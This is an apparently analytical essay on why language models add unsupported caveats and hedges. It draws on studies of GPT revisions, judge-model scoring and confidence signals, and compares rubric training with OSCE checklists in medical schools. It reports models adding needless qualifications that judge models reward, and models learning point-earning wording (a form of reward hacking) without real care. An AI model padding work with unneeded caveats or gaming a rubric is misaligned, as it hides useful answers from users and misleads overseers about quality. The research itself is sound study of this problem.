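In professional writing, some models add qualifications that the text doesn't support. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise them to hold up under peer review. Each model saw only the paragraph. A judge model counted the qualifications that had no support in that paragraph, such as a statement that the results "do not by themselves establish" something. In paragraphs analysing results, the originals had 0.04 of these per 100 words, while GPT-6 Astra's revisions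 had 1.30. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost none.

The number of such qualifications depended mostly on the request. The models added none when Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, many when asked for scientific accuracy with no mention of review, and the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns.

A qualification that one paragraph doesn't support could still be right, so two PhD students checked 60 of them against the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. The redundant ones typically repeated a limit already stated in the paper. Astra did better when it withdrew a claim. Of the 18 changes that both students called retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and 1 was unnecessary. Astra could recognise an overstated claim, but most of its extra caveats gave a careful reader no new information.

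Judge models still rewarded the caveats. Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the unsupported qualifications from 144 revised paragraphs, and two AI reviewers scored both versions from 1 to 10. Deleting the qualifications lowered the overall score by 0.82 and the soundness score by 1.12. Scores fell more when more words were deleted, so lost content may explain part of the drop. Even so, a developer who trained a writing model on such scores would be rewarding caveats that the students mostly found useless. Liao and colleagues say they can't tell which part of the GPT models' training led to the habit.

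Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, found the same habit in business reports and attributes it to an imagined critic whom the model seems to be answering. One project draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five. When GPT-6.1 Sol expanded the draft into a report, it added that delivering the technology alone would not prove that the project had met its objectives, though nobody had claimed it would. Across 25 drafts, a judge model counted 59 such additions.

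Telling the model to avoid defensive writing cut the number of defensive additions to 7, but unsupported facts in the reports rose from 2 to 51. Chang got better results by dividing the work among three copies of the model. One raised objections, a second kept those that a reader would probably share, and a third wrote the report after seeing only the approved points. Those reports had 2 defensive additions and no unsupported facts. The sample is small and no people judged the reports, but the 51 unsupported facts are a reason to be careful with blanket bans on hedging like the one Moonshot describes.

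Professional text can be heavily hedged without a language model writing it. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), Tao, Kahraman and colleagues examined online tools that tell businesses which duties they have under the EU's AI law. They entered six scenarios into eight tools and searched the 48 reports for 213 words and phrases that signal doubt. On average, 65.0% of the sentences in a report contained at least one, and the averages for individual tools ranged from 34% to 92%. The rate in collections of scientific writing is between 13% and 23%, though legal guidance has more reason to be conditional.

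All eight tools are questionnaires that follow fixed rules, so rubric training can't explain their wording. More likely, the people who wrote the reports didn't want to promise a legal conclusion. If a language model hedges its answer to a legal question in the same way, it may be copying this kind of report.

Some of these hedges are justified, because legal duties depend on facts that a questionnaire doesn't collect. Tao and colleagues object that the reports often don't distinguish a missing fact from a condition in the law itself. They recommend stating the current conclusion, naming the unresolved fact and explaining how the answer would change once the user supplies it. The committed answer in the care example follows this pattern.

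### What readers make of them

Liao and colleagues also had four PhD students each read 20 paragraphs, some that Astra had only polished and some that it had revised to answer a reviewer's concerns. No student saw both versions of the same paragraph.

| What readers rated | Polished | Revised for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1 to 7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Flow (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 5.25 |
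| Effort needed (1 to 7, higher is harder) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| Ease of finding the main claim (1 to 7) | 6.10 | 5.78 |
| How certain the authors seemed (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 100% | 100% |

The caveats seem to have made the text harder to read and the writers sound less sure, but readers still understood it, at least as far as two easy questions per paragraph could show. Sounding less sure is an improvement where the original claimed too much. These figures are suggestive at best, because there were only four readers and the versions differed in more than their caveats.

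*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested signals of confidence in chatbot answers in a much larger experiment. In it, 5,151 people evaluated answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, some right and some wrong. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage, information about sources or wording that matched the confidence, and others had no signal. The signals slightly changed people's trust in the chatbot and their view of its accuracy, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever signal they saw.

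Interviews with eight users suggest that the effects were small partly because people interpreted the confidence signals differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. Another would use the signal to decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is what an informative hedge should help readers do.

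The wording of a hedge also matters. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." affected how far people trusted a model's answers and relied on them. The effects were highly sensitive to phrasing, so "it can be hard to know what the future holds" may not work like a first-person admission of doubt. In another experiment they cite, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. Highlighting could lead people to reject many right answers from the models that Sadi and colleagues tested, since 36% of those models' hedged answers were correct.

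Evidence on stock disclaimers is weaker. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages about finance, health or AI. Each passage had a standard disclaimer in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top, or had none. People rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5, and its placement made no significant difference. The average was 3.40 for bold disclaimers and 3.12 for passages without one. Because people reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, these ratings can't show whether disclaimers work. One participant became more confident in the AI because they took the disclaimer as a sign that it was aware of its limits.

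Todkar cites research on warning fatigue, in which people stop noticing a message they see repeatedly, and suggests that it explains why banners had little effect on passages about AI. The average influence of those passages was 3.11 with a banner and 3.12 without any disclaimer, and a gap of 0.01 is no evidence either way. The survey compared placement, subject and persuasive wording, but it did not test repetition.

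None of these reader studies compares a stock caveat with a specific one. Warren and colleagues varied the kind of signal, Todkar used fixed wording for each subject, and the revisions that Liao and colleagues tested mixed useful caveats with redundant ones. The studies also don't record whether anyone followed a referral. A direct test would show people the same advice with a stock caveat, a specific caveat or no caveat, make the advice wrong in some cases, and record whether they accept it, check it or see a professional.

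### The case for a standard warning

A model can add a specific caveat only when it detects a reason for doubt, and Sadi and colleagues found that most wrong answers came without any sign of doubt. A standard warning covers those answers too, and it reaches people who don't know that a fluent answer can be false. Sharma and colleagues argue that every medical answer should include a disclaimer, even when the model is highly accurate, because users may mistake an authoritative tone for a clinician's approval. They also want the disclaimer to vary with the seriousness of the case.

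A warning seems to take little of readers' time. Suppose it takes three seconds to read and one reader in 10,000 would otherwise put off an urgent appointment. Reading it would take all 10,000 readers about eight hours in total, which is worthwhile if that one reader acts on the warning.

A caveat is less worthwhile for a reader who has seen it a hundred times and skips it. A warning that is the same on every answer doesn't help readers tell which answers to doubt, and it can make an urgent instruction easy to miss. That is why the clinicians' criteria for the feverish baby penalize a buried referral.

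A developer can keep most of the benefit of a standard warning by placing it in the interface instead of the answer. Software can display the same sentence every time without any training, so the rubric can reward only warnings that depend on the case. People who read an answer through another company's product might not see the interface notice, so the standard warning may still belong in the answer there.

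## What checklists did in examinations of people

Medical schools have scored people on procedural checklists for decades, and they can compare the scores with a separate measure of ability, such as years of training or an expert's opinion. They mainly use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move through a series of stations, usually spending five or ten minutes at each. At many stations, an actor or volunteer plays a patient. *Empathy, Introversion and the OSCE*, an essay by a second-year medical student, describes an OSCE with twelve stations that tested skills including physical examination, history taking and confidentiality.

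Examiners usually score a station with a checklist or an overall rating. A checklist has yes-or-no items, such as "asks about allergies" or "shows empathy", and the examiner adds up the ones the candidate met. For an overall rating, an expert rates the performance on a scale with several steps. The checklist is much like a rubric of presence-based criteria, and the overall rating is the closest equivalent of rubric-free judging.

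### Whether scores rise with experience

If a checklist measures clinical skill, experienced doctors should outscore students on it. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) makes the best-known claim that they don't. This is probably because an experienced doctor can reach a diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions, while a student asks all the standard ones and gets a point for each. But the study used only two stations, both in psychiatry.

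The evidence from surgery was similar but milder. In 1996, Regehr and colleagues put 53 surgical residents, with one to six years of training, through eight 15-minute stations where they operated on models. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while another gave only an overall rating. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the same surgeons' overall ratings raised this to 71%. The surgeons who never saw a checklist gave ratings that were about as good, so filling one in first didn't improve the examiner's judgment.

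Wood and Pugh re-examined the question two decades after Hodges and colleagues, with a wider range of cases. They analysed 27 stations from three sittings of an examination for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. At 13 stations, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training. At only one did the ratings rise while the checklist scores did not. The results show that the failure Hodges and colleagues reported is uncommon in general medicine, but they don't show that the two methods are interchangeable, because the remaining 13 stations fitted neither pattern.

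In the largest comparison, *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015) found 45 studies, with 1,819 trainees, that had used both methods. The table shows each method's average reliability, where 1 means perfect consistency.

| Consistency between | Checklist | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners watching the same performance | 0.81 | 0.78 |
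| Items on the same form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Stations in the same examination | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Examiners agreed with each other about equally well whether they used checklists or overall ratings, which contradicts the older view that checklists only look objective. The two methods usually separated junior from senior trainees to a similar degree, and where one did better, it was usually the overall rating. Scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.76 across the 16 studies that reported one.

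That correlation is probably too high, because the same examiner completed both forms in 39 of the 45 studies. Items on the rating forms may be highly consistent with one another partly because an examiner's general impression influenced every item. Nearly all the studies tested technical skills such as surgery, endoscopy and resuscitation, and Ilgen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds of task, which would include comforting a patient or advising a family.

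Checklists can work very well when there is one correct procedure. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* reports that a checklist for washing and gowning before an operation separated novices, intermediates and experts when reviewers scored videos without knowing who was in them. Missing any step counts as failing overall, because a surgeon who skips one may contaminate the patient. But a fixed procedure doesn't guarantee that a checklist will work well. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of an emergency care course with 144 participants, checklist scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with overall ratings. The overall ratings were modestly related to results on a knowledge test (0.27), but the checklist scores had no significant relation to those results.

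### Shorter checklists

Part of the trouble comes from checklist items that reward thoroughness for its own sake. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, started with six cases, each with a checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians picked out the items that helped distinguish between possible diagnoses. The researchers scored 155 final-year medical students on both the full and the shortened lists.

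The shorter lists were better on most measures. The actors playing the patients filled them in more accurately (0.84 against 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement), and individual items separated strong students from weak ones better (0.42 against 0.28). Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that a student can perform thoroughness items without thinking, so the points for them are weak evidence of clinical reasoning. "Recommends consulting a professional" is this kind of item when the case doesn't call for a referral.

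The improvement came from rescoring the same performances. If a school told students that it would score only the shorter list, they might learn to perform those items, too, without thinking. The clinicians also had to know the diagnosis to choose the items, which is easier for chest pain than for the question about the 83-year-old mother.

Examination designers have since also moved from simple yes-or-no items towards key features and items that combine several actions, according to *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* by Homer, Fuller and colleagues. *ProRubric* groups rubric criteria in much the same way. Not all the older complaints about checklists therefore apply to current ones.

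### "I'm sorry to hear that"

The closest parallel to a ritual hedge in these examinations is the stock expression of sympathy. Laughey, Brown and Finn (2020), in *'I'm sorry to hear that'*, interviewed 19 physician associate students at two UK medical schools. The students said they made sympathetic remarks in OSCEs because the mark scheme required it. One said the phrase sounds false "because it's something you are saying because you have to tick the box". Another got negative feedback in a practice examination for showing no empathy, though the student said empathy would not have been natural in that situation.

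Laughey, Brown and Finn use "empathic dissonance" for the students' discomfort at expressing sympathy they don't feel. The students preferred to show concern by listening, by sitting at the patient's level or by finding a treatment that helped. They also saw doctors use the phrase to avoid engaging with a patient, saying it and moving on to the next question. Critics of rubric training suspect the same kind of displacement in AI models.

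Later interviews with 13 senior medical students and 9 tutors produced similar accounts. *Empathy in Medical Education* (Laughey, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) quotes a student who described dropping "oh that must be really hard?" into an OSCE to get the mark. The tutors knew about the problem, and one had told students to avoid stock phrases and find words that felt right to them.

*Scenes, symbols and social roles* describes an examination, observed by researchers, in which an actor playing a patient disclosed a death in the family. The candidate acknowledged it with a few perfunctory words and little eye contact.

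The habit can also spread outside the examination. *Being kind in unkind spaces*, a study of empathy training in medical schools, describes a first-year student who told a friend he was really sorry when a delivery app didn't have the friend's breakfast sandwich. He asked himself, "Why the hell did I just use that with a good friend?" He called it his "doctor voice" and decided he would have to keep it out of his private life.

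These accounts come from small numbers of volunteers. They show that some students recite sympathy for marks, but not how many. They also can't show that the checklist caused it, because teachers in clinics asked for the phrases too. A phrase can also be insincere without being uninformative, and a patient may be glad to hear "I'm sorry" even from a doctor who feels nothing.

Harada, Hirayama and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the empathy of medical students during medical interview training in Japan*, asked people playing patients whether fifth-year students had treated them with empathy. Of the behaviours the researchers examined, using empathic phrases correlated most strongly with feeling treated that way. A checklist item that rewards such phrases may therefore measure something patients value. Warm students may also be more likely to use the phrases, in which case teaching them to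 everyone would weaken the link.

Empathy is hard to score by any method. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) combined 188 reliability estimates from 39 studies. The average consistency across stations was 0.66. Scores for interpersonal skills were more consistent than scores for clinical skills within a station, but less consistent across stations. A candidate who seems considerate with one patient may not seem so with the next, and a model that seems to hedge well in one response may likewise not seem to in another.

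Laughey, Brown and Finn recommend that schools stop assessing empathy at every station and perhaps keep it for a few, such as breaking bad news. The criterion would then apply only to cases that call for it. HealthBench's physicians limited their emergency-referral criteria in the same way. Students wouldn't lose marks for reciting an empathetic phrase at the other stations.

### A judgment that comes before the criteria

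The problem also occurs outside medicine. D. Royce Sadler, an Australian scholar of assessment in higher education, argued that preset criteria cannot capture a qualitative judgment, such as a teacher's judgment of an essay. In his view, an experienced marker first judges the whole essay and then finds the reasons, which differ from essay to essay. A list written in advance will miss some of those reasons and include criteria that don't matter for the essay being marked, so adding up the marks for each criterion can give a weak essay a higher total than a strong one.

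The committed answer about the care home fits this description. One of its best features is its last sentence, which says the daughter should tell her mother now what would change the plan. Few rubric writers would have thought of that in advance, and requiring it in every answer would be silly. Writing a separate rubric for each question doesn't solve the problem, because the writer still hasn't seen the answers.

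If markers follow Sadler's argument, their mistakes are harder to contest. A student who loses marks for "does not discuss the counterargument" can point to the paragraph that does, but has no such reply to "not quite a first-class essay". A developer has the same problem with a reward model that gives a low score and no reason. The argument also depends on the marker being good at judging work as a whole. Judge models that favour long or vague answers are poor at this, and a list of criteria may be safer when the judge is poor.

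### What checklists protect

A checklist also limits how much the examiner's opinion of a candidate can affect the score. An examiner who dislikes a candidate's accent still has to credit a question the candidate asked. In *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*, Sherbino summarises the debate as a choice between standard methods, which tend to reward superficial features, and expert impressions, which let in the examiner's bias.

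This argument overstates the evidence that checklists make scoring more consistent. Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, scored 39 medical students with detailed checklists and 57 others with a single overall rating at each of the same eight stations. Examiners were equally consistent with either method, and the scores were about equally related to a multiple-choice test. Van der Vleuten, Norman and de Graaff (1991) reached a similar conclusion from earlier studies, and warned that making scoring more objective can trivialise what an examination measures and distort how students study.

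None of these figures measures bias directly. Two examiners with the same prejudice will agree with each other, which makes a biased rating look reliable. Equal reliability therefore doesn't refute the claim that checklists are fairer.

A checklist also shifts some of the subjective judgment from the examiner to whoever writes the list. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors often disagree about which items to include and how much each should count. But this disagreement happens in writing before the examination, and the result applies equally to every candidate. A published rubric has the same advantage over a reward model.

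### Students and models

The comparison with language models is strongest in how people respond to easy points. Students who knew that a sentence would earn a mark said it, including some who thought it was false or out of place. A model can develop the same habit without knowing what earns points, because training makes wording that earned points more probable. In both cases, the points reward an outward sign of care, which takes far less effort than care itself.

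Students, however, go on to treat patients. When a patient looks hurt or stops talking, the doctor learns something that wasn't on the checklist. Several students in the interviews resolved to do better after watching a senior doctor break bad news coldly. One said that with a real patient they would do more than pass a comment and move on. A model trained only on a rubric gets no such correction unless the developer adds a signal from users, which may have its own biases.

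Models are also scored far more often than students. A student who sits a twelve-station examination gets twelve sets of marks and learns most of what they know elsewhere. Mahmoud and colleagues had 12,519 medical training questions. At sixteen answers per question, one pass through them would produce about 200,000 scored answers, and each group of answers changes the model. A trick that a few students use now and then to exploit a checklist could become a model's standard way of answering.

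Reviews of examinations offer limited reassurance about models trained on rubrics, because the people examined had gained most of their skill from practice. Ilgen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between checklist scores and overall ratings, which suggests that a rubric could be a reasonable way to compare models that haven't trained on it. After rubric training, the two kinds of scores can diverge sharply, as Mahmoud and colleagues found.

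An examiner also has more evidence than a judge model. If a candidate responds to a bereavement without looking up, an attentive examiner can notice the lack of interest and mark it down. In a text answer, "I would encourage you to speak to a professional" looks the same whether or not anything in the case prompted it. The judge can only compare the sentence with the facts of the case, which takes more skill than checking that the sentence is there.
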